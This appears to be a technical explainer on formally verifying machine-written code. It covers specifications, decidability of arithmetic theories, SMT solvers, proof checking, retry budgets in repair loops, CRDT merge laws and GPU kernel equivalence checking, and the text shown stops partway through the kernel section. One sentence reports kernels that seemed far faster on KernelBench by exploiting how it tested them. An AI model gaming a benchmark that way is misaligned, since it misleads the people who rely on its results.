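# Formal verification of AI-generated algebraic and finite-state code: where it applies and where it cannot

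## What it takes to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a stated requirement on every input the requirement covers. Testing, the more familiar alternative, checks only some of those inputs. A survey, *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces the idea of proving programs correct to a paper that Alan Turing presented in Cambridge in 1949, whose ideas Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare rediscovered and developed in the late 1960s. Formal verification has mostly been used where safety or security is critical, partly because proofs took experts a long time to write. Language models produce code faster than people can review it, as Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, which increases the need for verification. They also write proofs, which can reduce the work required of experts.

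### One function, two kinds of arithmetic

The function below, in the language Java, should return the absolute value of a whole number.

```java
int abs(int x) {
    return x < 0 ? -x : x;
}
```

That text is the program. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do. Here it might say that for every x, abs(x) ≥ 0 and abs(x) equals either x or −x. Without the second condition, a function that always returns 7 would pass. A proof also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the program, so one has to decide what `x` and the minus sign stand for. Suppose they stand for the integers and ordinary negation. Then the proof takes one line and has two cases. If x is negative, the function returns −x, which is positive; otherwise it returns x, which is not negative.

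Unlike a mathematical integer, a Java `int` has only 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, which documents a bug-finder's warning, explains that the lowest value therefore has no positive counterpart. Negating it gives the same value back, so the specification fails on exactly one input out of 4,294,967,296. A million random tests have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting that input. A proof attempt over a 32-bit model must run into it. A proof over the mathematical integers never will, and though valid, it concerns a different function from the one that runs. Java's maintainers dealt with the case by changing the program. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* proposed a companion function that throws an exception on the lowest value. They could instead have kept the program and excluded that input from the specification.

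Experts miss this gap too. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct, and then tested, in a well-known programming textbook. The search computes the midpoint of two positions by adding them and halving the sum, and the addition can overflow with 32-bit integers.

### Safety, liveness and what a tool can promise

The absolute-value function returns at once, so its specification only has to relate an output to an input. A server or a lift controller keeps running, so its requirements concern whole runs. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides such requirements into safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

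*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of safety and liveness. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a run in P. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a run in P. Suppose two programs share a printer. "They never print at the same moment" is a safety property, and a short recording of one clash refutes it. "Whoever asks for the printer eventually gets it" is a liveness property. No finite recording refutes it, because even after a year of waiting the printer might still become free in the next second.

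Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the usual notion of correctness, the safety property is partial correctness (if the program finishes, its answer is right) and the liveness property is termination. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever. A program that loops forever satisfies every partial-correctness specification because it never finishes with a wrong answer, so if a language model generates such a loop, it will pass any checker that tests only for partial correctness.

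A class of questions is decidable if a single algorithm always halts with the correct yes-or-no answer to every question in the class. Whether a loop-free function of one 32-bit integer ever returns a negative number is decidable, since a computer can run all 4.3 billion cases. With two 64-bit inputs, the question is still decidable, but there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ cases, too many to run in practice. No algorithm can answer the question for every program with unbounded memory.

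A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true of the model, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A verifier that is sound, complete and always halts would be exactly the algorithm that decidability requires, so where no such algorithm exists, a verifier must lack at least one of these properties, usually completeness. The Linux kernel, for example, lets users load small programs into it once a built-in verifier has established that they are safe to run. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes n bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − n bytes directly after them. The second write can never go past byte 800, but the verifier keeps only a range for each quantity. Both n and 800 − n lie between 0 and 800, so as far as the ranges show, their sum could reach 1,600, and the verifier rejects the program even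 though it is safe. This inconveniences the programmer but does not endanger the kernel, whereas an unsound verifier could accept a program that does.

### Three kinds of tool

A model checker takes a model, classically one with finitely many states, and a property that the model's runs should satisfy. The property is usually written in a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". The checker explores the reachable states and either reports that the property holds or returns a counterexample. For a safety property, the counterexample is a run that leads step by step from a starting state to the violation, which makes it very useful for debugging.

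An SMT solver takes a logical formula over numbers, bit vectors, arrays and similar data. It returns values that make the formula true or reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, though sometimes it runs out of time without a useful answer. To prove a property, one asks the solver for a violation. For example, to prove that abs(x) is never negative, one asks for an x with abs(x) < 0. Over 32-bit integers, the solver returns x = −2,147,483,648. Over unbounded integers, it answers "unsatisfiable", which amounts to a proof. SBV, a library that sends such queries to SMT solvers, includes a midpoint calculation like Bentley's among its examples, and the check reports an addition overflow. Program verifiers such as Verus, for the language Rust, automate the procedure. Verus translates a program and its specification into many such formulas and, as Philipp describes, accepts a function only if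 the solver z3 finds every one of its formulas unsatisfiable.

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks a proposed proof of a statement and either accepts it or returns an error. It can handle statements far beyond what a solver can settle unaided, including statements about infinitely many cases, but somebody has to supply the proof. Lean's kernel, the part that finally accepts or rejects a proof, is about 5,000 lines of C++ according to *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026), and it only checks whether a given proof proves a given statement.

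### Why the author of a proof does not matter

Even when finding a proof takes an enormous search, checking it takes hardly any. Philipp gives a small example. Let x and y each be true or false, and consider four conditions: (1) x or y; (2) x or not y; (3) not x or y; (4) not x or not y. No values of x and y satisfy all four. If some did, a solver would supply them and anyone could plug them in. The answer "unsatisfiable" on its own leaves nothing to check, so the solver should also supply a certificate, which here has two steps. First, suppose x is false. Condition 1 then forces y to be true, which violates condition 2, so x must be true; call this condition 5. Second, condition 3 now forces y to be true, which violates condition 4. The certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, in order ("1, 2" for the first and "5, 3, 4" for the second), so the checker doesn't have to search.

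It does not matter who wrote the certificate, because if it contains an error, deliberate or not, some step does not follow and the checker rejects it. This is how Linux can accept the buffer program after all. An untrusted SMT solver outside the kernel produces a proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes, whose central step cancels n against −n and leaves 800. A small checker inside the kernel then replays the proof. The checker itself must be correct, however, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the one they set out to replace.

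A language model can take the solver's place. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), an AI-assisted hardware project, Lean's kernel checked every mathematical claim and no human reviewed the proofs. People checked only that each proof had passed and that its statement was the intended one. The language model can propose both the code and the proof, and it can make any number of mistakes, as long as a sound program makes the final check and the model cannot alter the specification.

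### How many attempts

A rejected attempt loses only time, so it is natural to try again. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the common pattern of generating a candidate, validating it, feeding the errors back to the language model for repair, and repeating up to some limit. *VeruSteer* (2026), a study of repair with Verus, describes the loop in detail. In each round, Verus takes the current program and returns the number of proof obligations it verified, the number of errors, and the error messages. A repair agent receives the program and one of the messages and generates candidate revisions. The system keeps an acceptable revision, or the old program if there is none. The run ends when Verus finishes with no errors, when the system cannot recognise a type of error in the messages, or when it reaches the limit on rounds. Reaching the limit does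 not show that the program is incorrect, since a proof may exist that the system did not find.

The size of the budget depends on how many attempts a success takes. If each attempt succeeds with probability δ, independently of earlier attempts, the first success comes at attempt k with probability (1 − δ)^(k−1) δ. The average number of attempts E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − δ)E, because there is always one attempt, and with probability 1 − δ it fails and the process starts over. So E = 1/δ.

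*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a pipeline of four stages: generating the code, compiling it, finding the conditions its loops preserve, and passing the SMT solver. Each stage repeats until it succeeds, and then the next begins. If every stage has the same success rate δ, the pipeline takes 4/δ attempts on average, which is 13.3 at δ = 0.3, 8 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.8. If the rates differ, the average is 1/δ₁ + 1/δ₂ + 1/δ₃ + 1/δ₄, and the stage with the lowest rate adds the most attempts. Three stages at 0.8 and one at 0.1 need 13.75 attempts on average, whereas a calculation from their mean success rate of 0.625 would give 6.4.

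An average also makes a poor timeout. At δ = 0.5 the 99th percentile in the simulations of Dantas and colleagues is 17 attempts, about double the mean. (Their formula for the tail, a constant times (1 − δ)^k, is too optimistic. To need more than 17 attempts is to have at most three successes in the first 17, which at δ = 0.5 has a probability of 0.64%, roughly a hundred times what the formula allows.)

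Dantas and colleagues ran 90,000 trials, and the averages matched 4/δ closely. But each trial drew its four waiting times from the distribution that the theorem assumes, so the trials confirm only the algebra, which was not in doubt. The doubtful assumption is that a single δ stays constant and does not depend on earlier failures. Dantas and colleagues used no language model in the trials and leave that test to future work.

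Earlier failures affect later attempts. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, gave two language models up to 64 attempts at Lean proofs, on 11 problems each. In one arm the model saw its failed proofs and the error messages, and in the other it started afresh every time. With Qwen3.6-27B, repair succeeded in 44.5% of runs and fresh starts in 62.8%, a gap that could still be chance on so few problems. With DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the rates were 24.5% and 75.3%, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. A likely reason is that the models copy their failed proofs. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-Prover reproduced the failed proof it had just seen in about 61% of samples. The formula 1/δ therefore suits fresh retries best, and most repair loops don't start afresh.

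The value of δ also changes from round to round. If δ were constant, the expected number of new successes could only shrink with each attempt. Yet in *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), which repairs infrastructure configuration files against an automatic scanner, the language model Opus fixed 17 items on the first attempt, 28 on the second and 1 on the third. Kiecker and colleagues, who checked repairs with compilers and tests rather than proofs, found that most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs and almost none came after five to seven. With a constant δ, every task would eventually succeed, but their curves flatten at a ceiling that differs from tool to tool.

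Part of that ceiling probably comes from differences between problems. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show that if a single attempt solves problem i with probability pᵢ, the chance of solving it within k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k, so each problem's failure rate falls exponentially with k. But pᵢ varies widely between problems, and in their mathematics data many values are close to zero. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts are needed. If half the problems have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.01, the mean is 0.455, which would imply about 2.2 attempts per problem, but the average number needed is about 51.

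The theorem guarantees eventual success only if δ > 0, and δ can be zero. No number of retries will produce a sound proof that the 32-bit `abs` never returns a negative number, because it sometimes does. Whether δ is above zero depends in large part on the program, not only on the language model. The first factor is the arithmetic the program uses. The same three lines had a property that was provable over one kind of integer and false over another. The second is how many states the program can be in. If the number is finite and not too large, a machine can check them all, but if there is no bound, somebody has to find an argument that covers them all at once. The third is whether anyone can write down, in a formal language, what the program is supposed to do. That takes one line for an absolute value, but nobody has managed it for a great deal of useful software.

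## Which algebraic properties can be decided automatically

An algebraic property is an equation that must hold for all inputs. Some are laws about one function, such as commutativity, f(x, y) = f(y, x). Others equate two formulas, as when a programmer or a language model replaces code with a faster version. The old code can then serve as the specification, so nobody has to write one. How hard the equation is to check depends mostly on the arithmetic. The easiest case is straight-line code (no loops or recursion) that only adds, subtracts and multiplies, because each output is a polynomial in the inputs.

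### Expanding both sides

Multiplying 47 by 36 at school takes four one-digit multiplications. Anatoly Karatsuba found in 1960 that three are enough. Write the numbers as 10a + b and 10c + d. Their product is 100ac + 10(ad + bc) + bd, and the middle term seems to need two multiplications of its own. But ac and bd are already available, and

(a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd = ad + bc,

so one more multiplication will do. Here it gives 11 × 9 − 12 − 42 = 45, and the whole product is 1200 + 450 + 42 = 1692.

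To prove the equation, a computer moves everything to one side and multiplies out the brackets, which gives ac + ad + bc + bd − ac − bd − ad − bc. It then collects like terms. Each of the four products appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so every coefficient is zero and the equation holds. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026) note in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that two polynomials over the real numbers agree everywhere exactly when all coefficients of their difference are zero. So if a term is left over, the equation fails for some input.

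Driscoll and colleagues extend the method to exponentials, which they need for the numerical kernels inside language models, covered in a later section. They consider sums of terms p(x)·e^(h(x)), where p and h are polynomials and no two of the exponents h differ only by a constant. Such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. With one variable, this is because one of the exponentials eventually outgrows all the others as x increases. After dividing the sum by that exponential, every other term tends to zero, so the polynomial that multiplied it must also tend to zero, which only the zero polynomial does. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. The problem therefore reduces again to comparing coefficients, provided one can tell whether a coefficient is zero.

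Multiplying out an expression can take a lot of computation. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)⋯(x₅₀ + y₅₀) fits on a line or two of code, but its expansion has 2⁵⁰ terms, about 10¹⁵. Driscoll and colleagues avoid this in practice because machine-learning code rarely contains deeply nested products of sums.

### Testing at random points

The alternative is to substitute numbers without expanding the brackets. Evaluating the fifty-factor product at one point takes 99 operations. Two different polynomials may agree at the chosen point, but the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the probability of this. Suppose a nonzero polynomial has total degree d, and one picks each input independently and uniformly from a finite set S of elements of a field (a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero). Then the polynomial is zero at that point with probability at most d/|S|. With one variable,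 this follows from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, and the general case follows by induction on the number of variables.

Karatsuba's equation has degree 2. Let p = 2⁶¹ − 1. Since p is prime, the integers modulo p form a field, and a wrong version of the equation passes one trial with probability at most 2/p, or about 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹. Two independent trials square this bound. The bound is nearly exact. If a language model omits the subtraction of bd, the two sides differ by bd, which is zero whenever b or d is zero. This happens with probability 2/p − 1/p².

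A nonzero result refutes the equation, but a run of zeros leaves a small chance that it is false. A test modulo p also misses an error if the coefficients of the difference between the two sides are all multiples of p. This can't happen when those coefficients are smaller than p in absolute value. For the general case, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) mentions the standard remedy of picking the prime at random.

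The randomized test takes polynomial time, but the best deterministic algorithms for general formulas take exponential time, according to Chukhin and colleagues. Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo showed in 2004 that a fast deterministic test would also imply lower bounds on circuit size that complexity theorists have sought for decades, so one is unlikely to be found soon. Low-degree polynomials over a fixed finite field are easier. Chukhin and colleagues deterministically test a degree-d polynomial in t variables, given by s operations, in time proportional to s·t^(d−1), which for degree 2 is s·t. They have no such result over the integers, because even code without variables can be hard to test. Squaring 2 sixty times in succession gives a number with more than 10¹⁸ bits, and deciding whether a number built up by operations like these is zero is as hard as the general problem.

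### What machine arithmetic does to the laws

Multiplying out brackets and collecting terms uses only a few laws: addition and multiplication are commutative and associative, multiplication distributes over addition, and subtraction undoes addition. Java's 32-bit integers obey all of these laws, because arithmetic that wraps around on overflow is arithmetic modulo 2³². So an equation that a computer proves by expansion also holds for machine integers, even when the arithmetic overflows.

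This assumes every operation uses the same width. Suppose the code for Karatsuba's step adds a and b as unsigned 32-bit numbers, then multiplies in 64 bits. With a = 2³² − 1, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0, the sum a + b wraps to 0, and the step returns 1 − 2³² instead of 1.

If expanding both sides of a polynomial equation gives different coefficients, the equation fails for some inputs over the reals, but it can still hold for every input over machine integers. For example, 2x(x + 1) is always zero modulo 4, because either x or x + 1 is even, yet neither coefficient of its expansion, 2x² + 2x, is zero modulo 4. Similarly, 2³¹·x² always equals 2³¹·x on 32-bit integers, because x² and x are both odd or both even. A checker that only compares coefficients would reject a correct optimisation that replaces one with the other.

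The cause is that 2 × 2 = 0 modulo 4, so a product can be zero although neither factor is. A polynomial can then have more roots than its degree (2x(x + 1) has degree 2 and four roots), and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma fails. Applying the lemma anyway can understate the risk that a random test mistakes a nonzero polynomial for zero. For example, modulo 2³², the polynomial 2³¹·x is nonzero at every odd x, but a random 32-bit input gives zero half the time. The lemma would put that chance at 1 in 2³² because the polynomial has degree 1.

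One can repair the coefficient check by identifying the polynomials that are zero everywhere. *The Ideal of Vanishing Polynomials and the Ring of Polynomial Functions* (2023) describes all of them, for any modulus n. The description uses the fact that k! divides any product of k consecutive integers. For example, 2³² divides 34!, so x(x − 1)(x − 2)⋯(x − 33) is zero for every 32-bit integer x. One gets a normal form by writing the polynomial as a sum of multiples of 1, x, x(x − 1), x(x − 1)(x − 2) and so on, and reducing the coefficient of the product with k factors modulo n/gcd(k!, n). Modulo 4, the coefficient of x(x − 1) matters only modulo 2. The polynomial 2x(x + 1) equals 2x(x − 1) + 4x, and both coefficients reduce to zero, so its normal form modulo 4 is zero.

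Hardware designers need to check whether two polynomials compute the same function on words of a fixed length, because their circuits use such words. *Automated Formal Equivalence Verification of Pipelined Nested Loops in Datapath Designs* (2017) gives two formulas whose difference is 8Y³ − 8Y² + 16Y. They are different functions on the integers but the same function on 4-bit words. A tool that keeps polynomials in a normal form for the word length detects this automatically. The general problem is NP-hard, so any tool will fail on some instances.

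A checker has to model integer wraparound to decide laws about order. For example, x + 1 > x fails for the largest Java `int`, and a checker can't detect this by rearranging terms.

Floating-point addition is not even associative. Double-precision numbers have 53 significant bits, so between 2⁵³ and 2⁵⁴ (roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ and 1.8 × 10¹⁶) they can represent only even integers. As a result, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0 because the sum in parentheses rounds to −10¹⁶. The same rounding makes Karatsuba's step return 0 instead of 1 when a = 10¹⁶, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0.

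Equations between doubles are still decidable, because a double has only 64 bits, but many of the useful ones are false. Driscoll and colleagues observe that an optimised kernel almost never matches the original bit for bit, since most optimisations reorder the arithmetic. They therefore prove that the two programs would agree if they computed with real numbers. Such a proof rules out a forgotten term, but it does not limit the rounding error.

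For very small types, a program can check a law by trying every combination of values. Checking associativity for an operation on 8-bit values means trying 256³ triples, about 17 million, which takes a moment. For 32-bit values there are 2⁹⁶ triples. If the operation is given as a table, there are faster methods. Rajagopalan and Schulman found a randomised associativity check in 1996 that takes about n² steps for n values instead of n³. *Linear-Time Verification of Rings and Fields* (2026) reports an algorithm that verifies all the laws of a field in n² steps, the time needed just to read the tables. According to *Classifying Identities* (2026), Rajagopalan and Schulman's method covers every law in which each variable occurs exactly once on each side. The distributive law a(b + c) = ab + ac has a twice on the right, so it needs a different algorithm. These table-based methods don't help with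 32-bit values, because each table would have 2⁶⁴ entries.

### What each kind of arithmetic costs

Real code also branches and compares numbers, so its properties mix equations with "if", "and" and "less than". An SMT solver handles this mixture by combining a search through the logical cases with a procedure for the arithmetic. The procedures it can use depend on the theory, meaning the symbols allowed in the formulas and what they stand for.

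| Theory | What the question may involve | Decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial identities | One equation with +, − and ×, for all inputs | Yes | Polynomial with random tests; exponential at worst without |
| Linear integer arithmetic (Presburger, 1929) | Addition, order, multiplication by constants | Yes | In NP without quantifiers; Cooper's procedure for the full theory is triply exponential |
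| Integer polynomials (Matiyasevich, 1970) | Whether an equation has a solution | No | No algorithm exists |
| Real polynomials (Tarski, 1940s) | Addition, multiplication, order | Yes | Doubly exponential with the standard method |
| Fixed-width bit vectors | The usual machine-integer operations | Yes | NP-complete without quantifiers if the width counts towards the size of the input |
| Arbitrary equational theories | Functions known only through given laws | No | A search finds any proof that exists, but may run forever |

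Quantifiers are the phrases "for all" and "there exists". Most program checks don't need them, because the solver only has to look for a violation. For a problem in NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but finding one may take exponential time in the worst case.

Linear integer arithmetic covers much everyday code, including array indices, buffer lengths and the absolute-value function over unbounded integers. The kernel check from the previous section, that n + (800 − n) never exceeds 800, is another example. Each additional layer of quantifiers makes formulas harder to decide, though researchers are still finding faster procedures. *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (Haase, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove one block of existential quantifiers in singly exponential time. All earlier procedures needed doubly exponential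 time, and the literature even contained a claim that nothing faster was possible.

Allowing variables to be multiplied together makes integer arithmetic undecidable in general. Hilbert asked in 1900 for an algorithm to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution, and in 1970 the work of Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich showed that there is none. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (Bayer, David and colleagues, 2025) proves that none exists even for equations with at most 11 unknowns, although the proof allows degrees up to 1.69 × 10⁶³. Equations with one unknown are decidable, as are equations of degree two with any number of unknowns. In the one-unknown case, any integer root must divide the constant term unless that term is zero.

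Multiplying out brackets decides whether two integer polynomials are equal everywhere, but no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary integer polynomial equation has an integer solution. A false identity is easy to refute by testing, because a nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point, whereas the solutions to an equation may be rare and far from any point tested. For instance, tests would support the claim that x² ≠ 61y² + 1 for all positive integers x and y until they reached the smallest counterexample, x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. (That equation has degree two, so an algorithm does exist for it.) Adding a precondition can therefore make a decidable property undecidable. "p(x) = 0 for all x" is decidable, but "p(x) = 0 whenever q(x) = 0" is not, because with p = 1 it holds exactly when q has no solution.

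Over the real numbers, all of these questions are decidable. *Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (England, 2024) gives the example of finding for which b the inequality x² + bx + 1 > 0 holds for all x. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition divides the plane of all pairs (b, x) into 17 cells, made up of seven regions, eight pieces of line or curve, and two points. The polynomial has the same sign throughout each cell, so testing one sample point per cell is enough. The method then finds the cells where the polynomial is zero or negative and projects them onto the b-axis. These projections cover b ≤ −2 and b ≥ 2, so the inequality holds for all x exactly when −2 < b < 2.

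Cylindrical algebraic decomposition is the only complete algorithm in practical use for real-algebraic problems, according to *A Variant of Non-uniform Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition for Real Quantifier Elimination* (Nalbach and Ábrahám, 2025). The computation it requires grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For a sense of scale, 2^(2ⁿ) is 65,536 for n = 4 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6. England describes newer versions inside SMT solvers that save work by covering the space with fewer, larger cells. These versions can solve more problems, but their growth is still doubly exponential.

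A verifier can also use the reals to prove facts about integers, since whatever holds for all real numbers holds for all integers. This method misses some facts, such as x² ≥ x, which holds for every integer but fails at x = 1/2. Equations like those of Driscoll and colleagues stay decidable when the exponential function is added, but the decidability result that *Automating Equational Proofs in Dirac Notation* (2024) cites for formulas with quantifiers and inequalities depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory.

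Restricting integers to machine width makes the problem decidable again, because there are only finitely many values. A solver can treat each bit as a true-or-false variable and search for an assignment that satisfies the formula. *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding* (Jonáš and Strejček, 2016) explains how the problem's complexity depends on how the input is measured. A 64-bit variable has 64 unknown bits, but the number 64 takes only two digits to write. Without quantifiers, the problem is NP-complete if the input size includes the width itself, but NEXPTIME-complete, a much harder class, if it includes only the width's digits, since a short formula can then contain exponentially long words. The NP-complete result is the relevant one for Java or C, where integers stop at 32 or 64 bits.

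Chukhin and colleagues report that an OpenAI algorithm from 2026 solves 3-SAT, the standard form of the underlying search problem, in time 2^O(n/√log n) when the number of conditions is proportional to the number n of variables. The result overturned a widely held conjecture, but it probably won't change how people verify programs, because √log₂ n is only about 4.5 even with a million variables.

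### Reasoning from laws alone

Sometimes a program calls a function whose code is unavailable, and only certain laws it obeys are known. For example, a library might guarantee that its `combine` operation is associative. Verification then means checking whether the desired equation follows from the known laws.

An equation follows from a set of laws exactly when a finite number of substitutions, each using one of the laws, transforms its left side into its right. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) cites this result, Birkhoff's completeness theorem, and also notes that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a sequence exists. A computer can try all sequences in order of length and will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may search forever if there is none.

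Whether verification is decidable can depend on which algebraic laws a program's functions are assumed to satisfy. *What's Decidable About Program Verification Modulo Axioms?* (2019) studies a restricted class of programs and adds laws for the functions they call. Verification remains decidable (PSPACE-complete) when functions are assumed to be commutative. With a single associative function, it is undecidable even whether one given path through the program can occur, and so verification is undecidable too.

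For some sets of laws, rewriting can decide whether two expressions are equal. It turns each equation into a one-way rule, such as 1·x → x, and applies the rules until none fits. The result is called a normal form. If this process always stops and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, two expressions are equal under the laws exactly when they have the same normal form. Expanding a polynomial and sorting its terms is an example.

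Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix found a way to repair a set of rules whose results do depend on the order. Take three rules for groups, where x⁻¹ is the inverse of x:

- 1·x → x
- x⁻¹·x → 1
- (x·y)·z → x·(y·z)

Two of the rules apply to (x⁻¹·x)·z. Cancelling first gives 1·z, which simplifies to z. Moving the brackets first gives x⁻¹·(x·z), which no rule simplifies further. The two results must be equal, so Knuth–Bendix completion adds the rule x⁻¹·(x·z) → z. It looks for such overlaps between rules and keeps adding rules until every overlap leads to a single result. For groups it finishes with ten rules, and a computer can then decide whether an equation follows from the group laws by simplifying both sides and comparing the results.

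Turning a set of laws into rewrite rules doesn't always finish, because some sets keep producing new rules forever. Commutativity is a separate problem. The rule x·y → y·x applies to its own result, so rewriting with it never stops, and practical tools sort the factors into a fixed order instead. When rewriting works, the steps form a proof that a small checker can replay. *frex dependently typed algebraic simplification* describes Frex, a library that simplifies expressions inside the programming languages Idris 2 and Agda and extracts certified proofs in this way.

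Many particular cases can be settled even though the general problem is undecidable. Bolan and colleagues took the 4,694 simplest laws for one binary operation and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. They answered all 22,028,942 questions and checked every answer in Lean. About 37% of the implications are true, and because implications chain together, only 10,657 of them needed a direct proof. Many of the false ones could be refuted with small tables of values. The hardest to refute took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Bolan and colleagues also found about 820 implications that hold for every finite set of values but fail for some infinite one. Because machine data is finite, a program could satisfy an equation that can't be proved by rewriting from its laws.

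### Three laws for a merge function

Laws can also serve as a specification. Suppose two servers each keep a copy of a setting, together with the time of its last change. When they exchange copies, each one merges the copy it receives into its own. In Python the function might be:

```python
def merge(a, b):
    return b if b.time > a.time else a
```

Messages between servers can arrive late, out of order or twice, and the copies should still end up the same. It is enough that the function obeys three laws:

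- merge(a, b) = merge(b, a) (commutativity)
- merge(a, merge(b, c)) = merge(merge(a, b), c) (associativity)
- merge(a, a) = a (idempotence)

The function only compares timestamps and returns one of its arguments, so each law is a quantifier-free formula about order and equality, which a solver can decide. Idempotence holds because both branches return a when both arguments are a. Associativity holds because both bracketings return the same one of the three items, the leftmost with the latest timestamp.

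Commutativity fails, and the solver returns a counterexample in which two items have the same timestamp but different values, such as (5, "red") and (5, "blue"). The function keeps its first argument when timestamps tie, so merge(a, b) is red and merge(b, a) is blue. If one server holds red and the other blue, each keeps its own value after every exchange, and the two stay different until somebody changes the setting again. A test with random 64-bit timestamps would almost never produce a tie, but ties are quite likely on a busy system whose clock counts in milliseconds.

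The repair is to compare the value as well when the timestamps are equal:

```python
def merge(a, b):
    return b if (b.time, b.value) > (a.time, a.value) else a
```

All three laws now hold because the function returns the larger of two pairs in a single ordering. If neither pair is larger, they are identical, so it no longer matters which one the function returns.

They hold if any two different values can be ordered, as text and integers can. Floating-point numbers include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), which is neither larger nor smaller than anything. With a = (5, NaN) and b = (5, 1.0), both comparisons are false, so the function again returns its first argument and commutativity fails. A proof over an abstract ordering would miss this, much as a proof over the mathematical integers misses overflow.

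The laws also don't require merge to keep the newest item, which the programmer surely wanted. A function that always keeps the oldest item satisfies all three laws and makes the servers agree on the wrong value. One more equation excludes this function by requiring the timestamp of merge(a, b) to be the maximum of the two timestamps.

Data types with merge functions of this kind are common in distributed systems and are called conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs). *Type-check your CRDTs!*, from the University of St. Gallen, presents Propel, a language for them in which programmers write laws such as commutativity into a function's type and the type checker tries to prove them. *Automated Verification of Fundamental Algebraic Laws* (2024) compares Propel with five other verifiers on 142 such properties and reports that Propel proves some on which the others fail or run out of time.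 Many merge functions work on lists or other data of unlimited size, where the laws need proofs by induction, which a later section covers.

### When no human help is needed

The check is automatic if the code has no unbounded loops, its operations belong to a decidable theory, and someone can write the property as an equation. The tool can handle a loop that always runs four times by writing out its body four times. It can also handle branches, though ten in a row can produce 1,024 cases. But if a loop runs n times and n can be any number, the output has no fixed formula to compare, even when each pass only adds and multiplies.

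The person who sets up the check has some choice of theory. A property that multiplies and compares integers may be undecidable over the mathematical integers. The same property is decidable over 64-bit words, which are closer to what the machine does, but the solver may not finish in a reasonable time. Over the reals, the solver may finish quickly but prove something slightly different from the intended property.

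An equation is a natural way to state that a new function does the same thing as an old one, or that the order of two arguments doesn't matter. Solvers can often handle preconditions and inequalities too, as long as the arithmetic is linear or the machine words have a fixed width. Within these limits, a language model only has to write the code, and the solver searches for the proof.

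## Machine-written numerical kernels and cryptographic arithmetic

Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which spend most of their time on a few operations such as multiplying matrices. Programmers call the small programs for these operations kernels (unrelated to the Linux kernel or Lean's). Even a slightly faster kernel can save a lot of money, so companies now use language models to write and optimise them. The usual check runs the new kernel on random inputs and compares its outputs with a slower reference's, up to some tolerance. This check is weak. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) points to kernels that seemed 50 to 120 times faster on KernelBench, the standard benchmark, because they exploited the way it tested them.

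Kernels suit algebraic methods because the matrix sizes are usually fixed in advance, so every loop runs a known number of times, and the numbers in the matrices rarely affect which instruction comes next. With the loops written out, each output is a fixed formula of the inputs. Verification is still difficult because hundreds of threads compute that formula together.

### From many threads to one formula

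Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, an equivalence checker for pairs of kernels in PTX, the assembly-like language of NVIDIA's GPUs. One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. For four inputs, the weights are

yᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₀) + e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + e^(x₃)).

A simple kernel uses four threads. Thread i computes e^(xᵢ) and stores it in memory that all four share. It then waits at a barrier until the other threads have stored theirs, adds up the four values and divides its own value by the sum.

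Volta runs this kernel on the symbols x₀ to x₃ instead of numbers. It runs thread 0 up to the barrier, then thread 1, and so on. Once all four threads have reached the barrier, it lets them continue. At the end, each output cell holds an expression like the one above.

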